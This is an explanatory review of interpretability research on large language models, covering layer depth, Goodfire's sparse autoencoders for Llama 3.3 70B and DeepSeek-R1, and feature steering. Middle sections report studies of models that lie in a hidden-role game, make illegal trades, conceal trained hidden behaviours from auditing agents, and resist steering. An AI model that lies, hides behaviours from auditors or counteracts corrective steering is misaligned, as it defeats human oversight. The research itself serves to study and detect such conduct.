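Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models and found that deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that a model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. Extra layers could therefore improve performance without adding new steps to the computation. For example, averaging 80 noisy estimates instead of 40 halves the expected squared error, although no estimate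 builds on another.

This may result from how developers build and train models. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was strongest in a design that reuses the same layers, so that knowledge available early is also available late. That would address the problem in the "Imagine" question. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models make better use of their layers if developers add them gradually during training. A future model trained this way might contain long chains of steps that current small models lack.

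### Reasoning models write the steps down

A reasoning model can answer the "Imagine" question by first writing "The performer is John Lennon". The name is then part of the text, so the second lookup can start from the first layer again. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. The number of steps the model can take this way depends more on the length of the text than on the number of layers.

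Hu and colleagues found no sign that reasoning training changes how a model uses its depth. They tested versions of the Qwen 2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, the change from replacing to strengthening came 0.64, 0.61, 0.65 and 0.73 of the way through the network in the four model sizes, almost the same points as in the base models.

Individual tokens may still differ in how much depth they need. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models including GPT-OSS-120B and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output. They counted the tokens whose logit-lens prediction came close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, predictions for words such as "and" settled early, while those for results after an equals sign settled late.

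Answers with a larger share of tokens whose predictions settled only in late layers were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four benchmarks. Each correlation was calculated from only five groups of answers, so individual values mean little, but 30 of the 32 were positive. This is compatible with the finding that late layers mainly refine the current prediction, because a prediction can settle late without the model having taken more steps.

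None of these experiments used the full DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 Thinking. Both have fewer layers than Llama 70B, so their higher capability scores cannot come from greater depth.

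## What did sparse autoencoders find in Llama 3.3 70B?

In December 2024, Goodfire released a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that tries to list the concepts represented in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Skipping or patching layers shows where a model processes information, but not which concepts it represents there. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that they knew of no more capable open model with interpretability tools. Other researchers have since used the SAE to study deception, claims of consciousness and hidden behaviours.

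### Encoder, decoder and loss

Goodfire trained this SAE much as it had trained an earlier one for Llama 3 8B, whose method it sets out in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $h$ of feature strengths, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

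ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. If $\beta$ is too small, the SAE can rebuild the activation from thousands of features that mean nothing individually. If $\beta$ is too large, nearly all the features stay off.

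The average number of active features per token is called $L_0$. A low $L_0$ is easier for people to read, but it doesn't show how good the reconstruction is. For that, Goodfire defines a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{l_{\text{SAE}} - l}{l_{\text{ablated}} - l}$$

Here $l$ is the model's normal loss when predicting text, $l_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and $l_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when the SAE's output is set to zero. Hypothetical losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0 would give 0.05. A result of 0 means the SAE captures everything the model needs for its predictions, and 1 means its output works no better than zeros.

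To steer the model, Goodfire changes some entries of $h$ to get $\tilde h$, then adds back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild:

$$\tilde{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{h} + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x})$$

This keeps reconstruction errors from damaging the model's output. It also means that steering can't touch anything the SAE has missed.

In the 8B model, Goodfire often found several "echo" features that respond to similar text. The sparsity penalty partly explains them, because it is the same for two features at strength ½ as for one at strength 1. Strengthening one echo feature usually brought out a behaviour, but preventing it often required suppressing more than one.

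### The released SAE

Goodfire gives the layers and $L_0$ values in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 50 of 80 | 19 of 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Dictionary entries | about 65,500 | about 65,000 |
| $L_0$ | 121 | 91 |
| Features removed | about 3.5% | about 30% |

The size of the 70B dictionary in this table is an estimate from the file size. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the download page, lists a file of 4.3 GB that stores 32-bit numbers. Each entry needs 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights, at four bytes each:

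$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^9}{2 \times 8{,}192 \times 4} \approx 65{,}600$$

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives 65,000 features for both the 70B model's SAE and the 8B model's. The nearest power of two is 65,536, which is eight times the width of the 70B model's residual stream. The number of features therefore did not grow with the model, although a larger model presumably represents more concepts. On average, about 0.2% of the features in the 70B SAE are active on a token.

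The difference in the percentage of features removed probably doesn't reflect a difference between the models. Goodfire removed features it considered harmful, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crimes. But McGrath and colleagues note that the percentages also include dead features, which never activate, and they don't give separate figures. The 8B SAE may have had many more dead features. Because features were removed, a concept missing from the released dictionary may still be represented in Llama.

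Goodfire trained both SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with chatbots. In its earlier work on Llama 3 8B, features learned from web text transferred less well to chat. Goodfire suspects that many features that influence a chatbot's behaviour occur on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text lacks. A broader mix of data gave more varied features, but more of them were dead or very rare, and the rest seemed less suitable for steering.

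Goodfire says it evaluated the SAEs for fidelity as well as sparsity, but neither its release posts nor the model card includes a reconstruction figure, so readers can't tell how much of layer 50's activations the 70B SAE captures.

### A map of the features

McGrath and colleagues published an interactive map of the dictionary, made with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional points into two dimensions and tends to keep neighbours together. They describe clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics and programming, and a large, detailed one for the sounds and characters of words. Features for name placeholders, citations and name prefixes are also grouped together. Features in another cluster distinguish finely between types of behaviour, but the researchers had not checked whether these features affect the model differently.

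Features for formatting tokens and stock phrases, such as the knowledge cut-off date at the start of every chat, appear as isolated points or small groups away from the centre. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this may be because special tokens often have very large activations. They also suggest that the model and the SAE may have memorised text that recurs so often and stored it differently from other text.

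To label the features in its earlier 8B work, Goodfire showed Claude texts that activate a feature at various strengths and asked what they have in common. Goodfire found that this works poorly for many of the most influential features, because they occur on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude describes the token instead of the information about the context that the 8B model stores there. The labels are also based on the text that activates a feature, so they may not describe how steering with the feature changes the model's output.

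### Steering towards pirate speech

To demonstrate steering, McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature for pirate speech. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it achieved the pirate style.

| Strength | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech |
| about 0.5 | The style shifts completely and the rating jumps |
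| 0.6 | Most facts are correct, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts are wrong, with nautical units such as knots and far smaller quantities |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong, but the rating is still high |

The feature clearly controls the style. It also damages the model's recall of facts, though McGrath and colleagues don't know how. The high rating at 1.4 shows a weakness in the evaluation, since the criteria left out factual accuracy. Asking Claude to check the facts would presumably fix this case, but the researchers warn that other problems may have gone unnoticed, and that people still need to read the outputs to evaluate steering. Goodfire's wider tests used the same approach, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring behaviours such as "melancholy" and "anxiety" from 0 to 10.

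### Limits of a one-layer dictionary

McGrath and colleagues say that their SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, because the training data was limited and no SAE yet reconstructs activations completely. They add that early evidence suggests larger SAEs alone won't solve the reconstruction problem.

The choice of layer also limits what an SAE can find. In the belief-tracking experiments on the closely related Llama 3 70B, the answer reached the last token only after layer 52, so an SAE on layer 50 would probably have missed it there. A feature can also be spread over several layers. Goodfire suggests this is why some features in the 8B model steered reliably while very similar-looking ones had little or no effect. An SAE on one layer contains only part of such a feature, and later layers add the rest unchanged.

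The best SAE depends on the task. According to McGrath and colleagues, steering works better with small, sparse dictionaries near the middle of the model, while classification probably benefits from large ones at early or late layers. The 70B SAE is a compromise between the two that favors steering.

### Do "deception" features control deception?

Several studies have steered Llama 3.3 70B with features whose labels mention deception. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) investigated whether a model that claims to be conscious is only role-playing. They told the model to keep focusing on its own focus, let it respond, and then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment.

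In each trial, the researchers randomly picked two to four features related to deception or role-play and either suppressed them (strengths from −0.6 to −0.4) or amplified them (0.4 to 0.6). The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with suppression and 16% of 50 trials with amplification. With either kind of steering, it never claimed to have experiences after control prompts, such as one about Roman history.

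If the model were role-playing when it claimed to have experiences, amplifying role-play features should have made those claims more common. It didn't, so Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They also steered the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and offer the results as further evidence that the features track honesty. The model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Steering had little effect on how readily the model produced violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages, so suppression doesn't seem to switch off that training in general.

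The effect on the answers about consciousness is large, but the argument about honesty is weaker. The TruthfulQA figures compare two steered models, and amplification may have lowered one score by damaging factual recall. The pirate feature, which is unrelated to honesty, introduced an error even at a strength of 0.6. If the two studies' scales are comparable, amplifying up to four features at 0.4 to 0.6 could well do more harm.

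*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) raises the separate objection that steering may change what the model internally represents as true, as well as whether it reports this honestly. In the paper's own tests, larger Qwen models denied sentience more confidently. It also points out that even an honest model may lack accurate knowledge about itself. Berg and colleagues don't claim that the model is conscious. They acknowledge that it could be imitating how people describe their experiences without representing this as role-play, and that steering might partly undo its training to deny consciousness.

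DeLeeuw and colleagues tested deception features on lies with a clear motive. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players have hidden loyalties, and wrote a transcript that casts the model as the secret leader just as the other players demand to know its side. If the model told the truth, it would probably lose. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

They then searched for deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B and set them to −1 or +1. None of these settings stopped the lies. In a version with teams of snails and slugs, the model kept claiming to be a snail although it was the leader of the slugs. By contrast, suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas. One of the deception features that failed has the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as a feature that changed the answers about consciousness in the earlier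 study. A feature that controlled honesty in general should have affected both the lies and those answers.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features for "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed off during most of a model's lies, and that only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. They observed this with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, not with the SAE for Llama 70B.

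The steering result on Llama is preliminary, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. They describe what the model did but don't report how often it lied at each setting. If the researchers suppressed only one feature at a time, echo features could have kept the behaviour going, which might also explain the failure.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to a 4-bit version of Llama 70B and sorted the responses by whether the model made the illegal trade, found it but didn't make it, or did neither. In plots of the SAE activations, trades and refusals formed visibly separate groups. But such groups could reflect the wording of the prompts, and DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how well the activations classify new examples. In their parallel test on the 8B model, the features that differed most concerned the topic (securities regulation,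 financial transactions and trading code) rather than dishonesty. The 4-bit weights may also have affected the 70B results, because quantization to 4 bits badly disturbed SAE features in Duan's tests on small models.

### Finding features by label or by contrast

Unreliable labels may account for some of the failures. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) compared two ways of choosing features in order to amplify the "dark triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) in Llama 3.3 70B, apparently with the same SAE.

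One method was to search the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". In the other, contrastive method, the model answered 140 items from personality questionnaires once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and the researchers looked for the features that differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three had labels about manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. The two methods identified no features in common.

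Berg and Lulla then tested the model on a standard questionnaire about the three traits and on 12 scenarios of their own, such as whether to report a colleague's error for personal gain. Both scales run from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker answers.

| Condition | Questionnaire | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features found by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 |
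| Prompt to act as a Machiavellian character | 4.66 | 4.83 |

The features found by searching labels changed how the model described itself but not what it chose in the scenarios, while those found through contrast changed both. This fits the results on lying, because DeLeeuw and colleagues also found their features by searching labels.

Berg and Lulla express the shift in the scenarios as an effect size of 10.6. This is a change of 0.77 points divided by the spread between five runs of the same questions on the same model, and it is so large because that spread is tiny. An ordinary prompt moved the score more than four times as far. The paper's figures also don't support its claim that the three features together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The separate increases are 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which add up to 0.85, more than the 0.77 points for all three together.

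Some of the effects may come from steering itself. Without steering, the model endorsed harm in 20% of moral dilemmas where the harm had little benefit. This rose to 48% when the researchers steered with the contrastive features, and to 40% when they steered with the same features in the opposite, supposedly kinder direction.

Steering again did not make the model's answers more deceptive. In two of the scenarios, the model could let a colleague take the blame or hide a defect in a car, and its answers stayed at the most honest score. Answers to these scenarios can change, since the average of 4.83 with the Machiavellian prompt is possible only if both rose to at least 3. Berg and Lulla also ran a game in which the model could mislead another player. Its answers were the same under every condition, including the Machiavellian prompt, so the game may be too insensitive to count as evidence.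 Their conclusion that exploitation and deception use separate pathways therefore rests mainly on the two scenarios.

### When the model recovers from steering

Steering can also fail because the model corrects itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while amplifying an unrelated feature. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it towards human body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly correct explanation.

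A judging model split each response into attempts and scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. Its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, no response contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether the difference between models comes from size, architecture or training. They counted only explicit corrections, so they may have missed less explicit ones.

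The restarts don't require the model to detect interference in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues started its answers with off-topic text, the model restarted more often without steering than with it (7–13.5% against 2–3%). It seems to react mostly to what it has already written. But that reaction didn't fully explain why the model stayed on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, text improved about twice as much after the model's own correction as it did after an on-topic passage of the same length that the researchers had supplied.

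McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the corrections, and found 26 candidates by comparing answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong questions. Setting all 26 to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, about 50 fewer in nearly 4,900 responses, while switching off random features did not reduce them. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute, but most corrections happened without them. Only about half of the features were more active in off-topic text, so the researchers dropped the name "off-topic detectors".

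The SAE comes from layer 50, but its directions were added at layer 33 because that gave better results. This agrees with Goodfire's view that steering works best near the middle of a model.

### Finding hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of the SAE's practical value. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

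With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. In another condition, it could also see the strongest SAE features from layer 50 on 50 general prompts, after a language model had filtered out incoherent results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the SAE gave "little benefit on any target model type". The best tool, which raised success to 58.0%, used another language model to write many different openings for the target model to continue. It used no information from inside the target model.

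The SAE may still contain useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes neglect a tool, fail to separate signal from noise or fail to reach the right guess from good evidence. General prompts may also fail to trigger a behaviour that appears only in special situations. Goodfire trained the SAE on the original Llama, so the SAE may have no feature for something a model learned later. But an auditor would face similar difficulties with a real model.

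### Other SAEs, and access to this one

Smaller models have broader collections of SAEs. According to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope and its successor cover the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families. All three include every layer and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, so researchers can follow a feature through the network. They can't do this with Goodfire's SAE, which covers only one layer.

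*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes somewhat larger models. It covers seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The 35-billion model is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, and the largest dense model has 27 billion.

| SAEs | Layers | Dictionary entries | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 80 | about 65,500 | 121 on average |
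| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5 27B | all 64 | about 80,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5 35B | all 40 | about 32,000 or 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

Qwen-Scope's SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token, so their $L_0$ doesn't depend on a penalty, as it does in Goodfire's SAEs. An extra loss term discourages dead features, and the Qwen team reports a negligible number of them in almost all its SAEs.

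The steering examples in *Qwen-Scope* resemble Goodfire's pirate test. In one, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. One of the strongest features was for Chinese, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. In another, steering with a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. *Qwen-Scope* also describes using features during training, for example by penalising those for a particular language so that the model switches languages less often. Steering language and style also worked well in Llama 70B.

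*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, but gave each only 8,192 entries, the same as the width of the residual stream. SAEs usually have many times more entries than that so that they can separate concepts that share the same dimensions.

Several of the studies on Llama 3.3 70B used Goodfire's online interface, which the company had discontinued by February 2026. The SAE can still be downloaded, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, offers it with automatic labels and steering. Neuronpedia's announcement, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, gives a limit of 256 tokens per prompt for batch requests. Matching features by number is more reliable than matching by label when repeating the earlier experiments, because a new set of automatic labels may describe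 the same feature differently.

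## Do sparse autoencoders and steering work the same way on large reasoning models?

Unlike Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Goodfire trained two SAEs on this 671-billion-parameter model in 2025. Hazra, Loeffler and colleagues presented them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model and for any model of this size. The SAEs contain readable features, as in Llama, but steering R1 differed in two ways. Steering failed when it began at the first token of the chain of thought, and steering some features very strongly returned the model to its normal behaviour. Goodfire says it has not yet systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it.

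### The two SAEs

Goodfire trained both SAEs on activations from layer 37 of R1's 61 layers, at almost the same relative depth as layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It trained the general SAE on a set of reasoning problems that it compiled and published, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. The Llama SAE learned from ordinary chatbot conversations, so the R1 SAEs probably cover problem solving better and everyday topics worse.

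Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, lists the settings of the mathematics SAE. The SAE's dictionary has 28,672 entries, four times the 7,168 dimensions of R1's residual stream. A setting called $k$ is 128, which presumably means that the SAE keeps only the 128 strongest features at each token. That is close to the Llama SAE's average of 121, but the Llama dictionary has more than twice as many entries, for a model with about a tenth of the parameters. With so few entries, the R1 dictionary probably merges concepts that a larger one would separate.

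The general SAE may well be the same size, because Goodfire's five example features from it are all numbered below 28,672. If the dictionary were twice as large, five features picked at random would all be numbered that low only about 3% of the time.

Neither the announcement nor the model card states how well the SAEs reconstruct R1's activations. The model card says that Goodfire first uploaded a wrong version of the general SAE and replaced it on 17 April, so anyone who downloaded it before then needs to repeat their work.

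According to Goodfire, the SAEs learned many features for behaviours central to reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Since few researchers can run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. These texts alone don't show whether a feature that is active on "Wait, that's wrong" represents the decision to backtrack or just the phrase. Steering could help distinguish the two, but Goodfire's two worked steering examples use other features.

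### Steering fails during the opening words

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response. This didn't work on R1, so Goodfire had to let the model write an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…" before steering.

Two observations suggest that R1 treats this opening differently from the rest of its reasoning. More than 95% of its English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found attention sinks, which it defines as tokens with far stronger average activation than normal. They were towards the end of the opening, whereas in other models Goodfire normally sees them at the very start of the response.

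Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in the reasoning traces used to train R1 that the model effectively treats them as part of the prompt. As further support, it reports that different features are active in three parts of the text: the prompt together with the opening, the rest of the chain of thought, and the final answer.

The hypothesis fits these observations but doesn't fully explain the failure. Steering that starts at the first token presumably continues after the opening, where steering does work, so steering the opening must somehow interfere with what happens later. It may change the wording of the opening, so that R1 continues from a start it has hardly ever seen. Or it may disturb the attention sinks, which later tokens may depend on.

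The SAE itself may also be less reliable at these tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that very large activations distort SAEs. It notes that the SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations above a certain size. Leaving out special tokens wouldn't help with R1, whose sinks fall on ordinary words.

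Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by writing the model's opening themselves and varying only the token at which steering starts. If steering during the opening still failed, a change in the opening's wording couldn't be the cause. They could then replace the opening with an unusual one of the same length. If R1 treats the familiar phrase as part of the prompt, steering should work from the first token of the unusual opening. If steering still fails there, the position in the text is the more likely cause.

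The strength of steering would need to be controlled too, because adding a fixed vector to a very large activation changes it proportionally less. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of another large open model, MiniMax-M2.5, deals with this by scaling the push to the size of the activation. In simplified notation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v$$

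where $\hat v$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is always a tenth as long as the activation, whether or not the token is an attention sink.

### Steering too hard brings back the original behaviour

When researchers strengthen a feature for dogs in most models, the output becomes more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. But with some R1 features, Goodfire found that at high strengths the model went back to what it would have done without steering. The output became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

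Goodfire illustrates R1's steering with two features, each at strengths of up to 10:

| Prompt | Feature | Strengths at which steering worked |
|---|---|---|
| "What is 1024 times 2?" | Division (22286) | 5, 6 and 7 |
| "What is the meaning of life?" | Answer quickly (15072) | 5, 6 and 7 |

The division feature is meant to make the model divide instead of multiply, and the other feature is meant to shorten its thinking. Goodfire presents the second as its example of oversteering. Both have the same narrow range, but two prompts are too few to show that this range is typical. Goodfire also doesn't report how often the reversion occurred across features. The steering strengths may not be on the same scale as those for the pirate feature in Llama, which took over the style at a strength of 0.5.

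Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects confusion when its activations are disturbed too much, then stops and corrects itself. Reasoning training might encourage this, since reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working, which suggests they have some internal signal of being "confused".

The reversion has other possible explanations. R1 might be responding to its own written output. If it starts to divide when the question asks for a product, ordinary backtracking would lead it to the right answer without any awareness of its activations. Alternatively, the parts of the model that use the division feature might respond only within a certain range of strengths, so stronger steering would stop working without any self-correction. This second explanation would make it easier to understand why Goodfire saw the effect with some features and not others, whereas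 a general detector of confusion should react to any strong enough steering.

Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, also recovered from steering, returning to the topic in some of the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues studied. But those restarts happen partway through an answer, while Goodfire describes the outcome changing as steering strength increases, so the two effects may have different causes.

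Several experiments could test Goodfire's explanation:

- **Look at the first steered tokens.** If R1 returns to multiplication without first writing anything about division, it can't be reacting to its own text.
- **Copy the text without the steering.** Researchers could give an unsteered R1 the beginning of a strongly steered answer. If it corrects itself just as often, the text is enough to explain the recovery.
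- **Add a random direction.** If the trigger is the total disturbance, a moderate push along the division feature plus a random push should also cause the reversion.
- **Repeat the test on DeepSeek-V3**, R1's base model, which lacks the reasoning training. If V3 reverts too, reasoning training isn't the cause.

The random push in the third experiment has to be the right size. Suppose that division works at strength 6 and the reversion appears at 9, and that both directions have length 1. Two random directions in 7,168 dimensions are almost at right angles, so the extra push needs a strength of

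$$r = \sqrt{9^2 - 6^2} \approx 6.7$$

for the two together to disturb the activation as much as division alone does at 9. If the model keeps dividing, the reversion depends on the division feature and not on the total disturbance.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) instead tests whether a model can detect steering at all. It adds a concept vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. A model that can report the added concept may still not use that ability to correct its answer.

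The cause matters for safety because researchers hope to use steering to suppress behaviours such as dishonesty. Goodfire warns that if reasoning models generally counteract such changes, suppression will need more sophisticated methods. McKenzie and colleagues raise the same concern about Llama. Resistance could protect a model from tampering with its activations, but it could also block steering meant to make the model safer, because the model can't distinguish the two.

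### Reasoning features in a distilled 8B model

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, also used an SAE to look for reasoning features. Their abstract mentions DeepSeek-R1, but their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small "distilled" Llama that DeepSeek trained on text written by R1. It has the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, with none of R1's experts and about 1% of its parameters, so these experiments did not test R1 itself.

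Their SAE is much better documented than Goodfire's:

| | Goodfire's mathematics SAE | Galichin and colleagues' SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B |
| Layer | 37 of 61 | 19 of 32 |
| Dictionary entries | 28,672 | 65,536 |
| Entries per dimension of the activation | 4 | 16 |
| Active features per token | 128 | 86 on average |
| Training text | OpenR1-Math | Half chatbot conversations, half R1's reasoning traces |
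| Variance explained | Not reported | 68.5% |

To find features involved in reasoning, Galichin and colleagues first compared R1's solutions with standard solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words that R1 uses much more often and that signal hesitation or reconsideration, of the kind of "perhaps" or "alternatively". They then gave each SAE feature $i$ a score:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = a_i\,H_i^{0.7} - b_i$$

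Here $a_i$ is the feature's share of all feature activity from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $b_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words and equals 1 when the response is perfectly even.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.3% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.2%. If it responds to only two of them, $H_i$ falls to 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.03%. The factor removes features that detect one particular word.

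Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features and judged by hand that 46 of them reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model by adding each feature's direction at twice the highest strength observed in their data. The table gives results for four of these features. Each score uses the majority answer from four attempts, and the figures in brackets are the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

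| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain reasoning features makes the model think for longer and is associated with better results. The evidence that the features change the length of the reasoning is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is four more correct answers. The researchers also chose nine of the ten features in the final tests because those nine did best on MATH-500, which inflates the gains on that benchmark. Feature 61104 gave the best AIME score while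 shortening the reasoning on all three tests, so longer thinking can't explain every improvement.

Feature 3942 resembles R1's "answer quickly" feature. It shortened the reasoning on every benchmark, with little loss of performance in mathematics but a 3.5-point drop in science.

### Do the two surprises appear in smaller models?

R1 may treat its opening as part of the prompt because its training traces so often began that way. If so, a distilled model should do the same, since it learned from R1's traces. Galichin and colleagues steered the distilled model while it generated its response and don't mention having to wait for the opening to end. In their example, the steered reasoning still begins with "Okay, so I have this problem" and then continues for longer, with extra checks.

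This is some evidence against Goodfire's explanation, but they didn't compare different starting points. Their features also affect thousands of tokens of reasoning, so steering might have worked better with a later start. The experiment with supplied openings would take little compute on the distilled model, because an 8B model fits on a single GPU.

Galichin and colleagues tried steering strengths from 1 to 8 with ten features on MATH-500, and found that 1 to 3 worked best without much damage to the model's abilities. They don't describe the reversion, a return to normal at higher strengths, but they didn't test for it either. They were looking for the best setting and measured accuracy, which can't show whether a particular steered behaviour had disappeared.

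Backtracking seems to be steerable in small models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) steered several distilled versions of R1 with vectors instead of SAE features. Adding or subtracting a vector changed how often the models backtracked and how uncertain they sounded about their reasoning. Goodfire reports no comparable test of the backtracking features in R1.

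Galichin and colleagues also tested whether reasoning features come from reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary web text, then continued its training after switching to the distilled model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature.

| What the SAE had seen | Share of the 46 features present |
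|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Distilled model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Distilled model and reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order |

So the features seem to require both a model trained to reason and text in which it reasons. But the method missed at least 40% of them even where all should have been present, so some of the zeros could be misses. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not detect a feature whose direction rotated during training. An SAE trained on DeepSeek-V3 would allow the same comparison for R1.

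### What Goodfire claims for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, using the 3 billion activations from its overnight run. It needed this many because larger models encode more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for small models.

Goodfire reports that it found "some interesting internal representations" with the SAE and can use the SAE's features to steer the model's chain of thought. It can also turn features up or down while the model is still reasoning. Goodfire considers this important because a prompt generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning.

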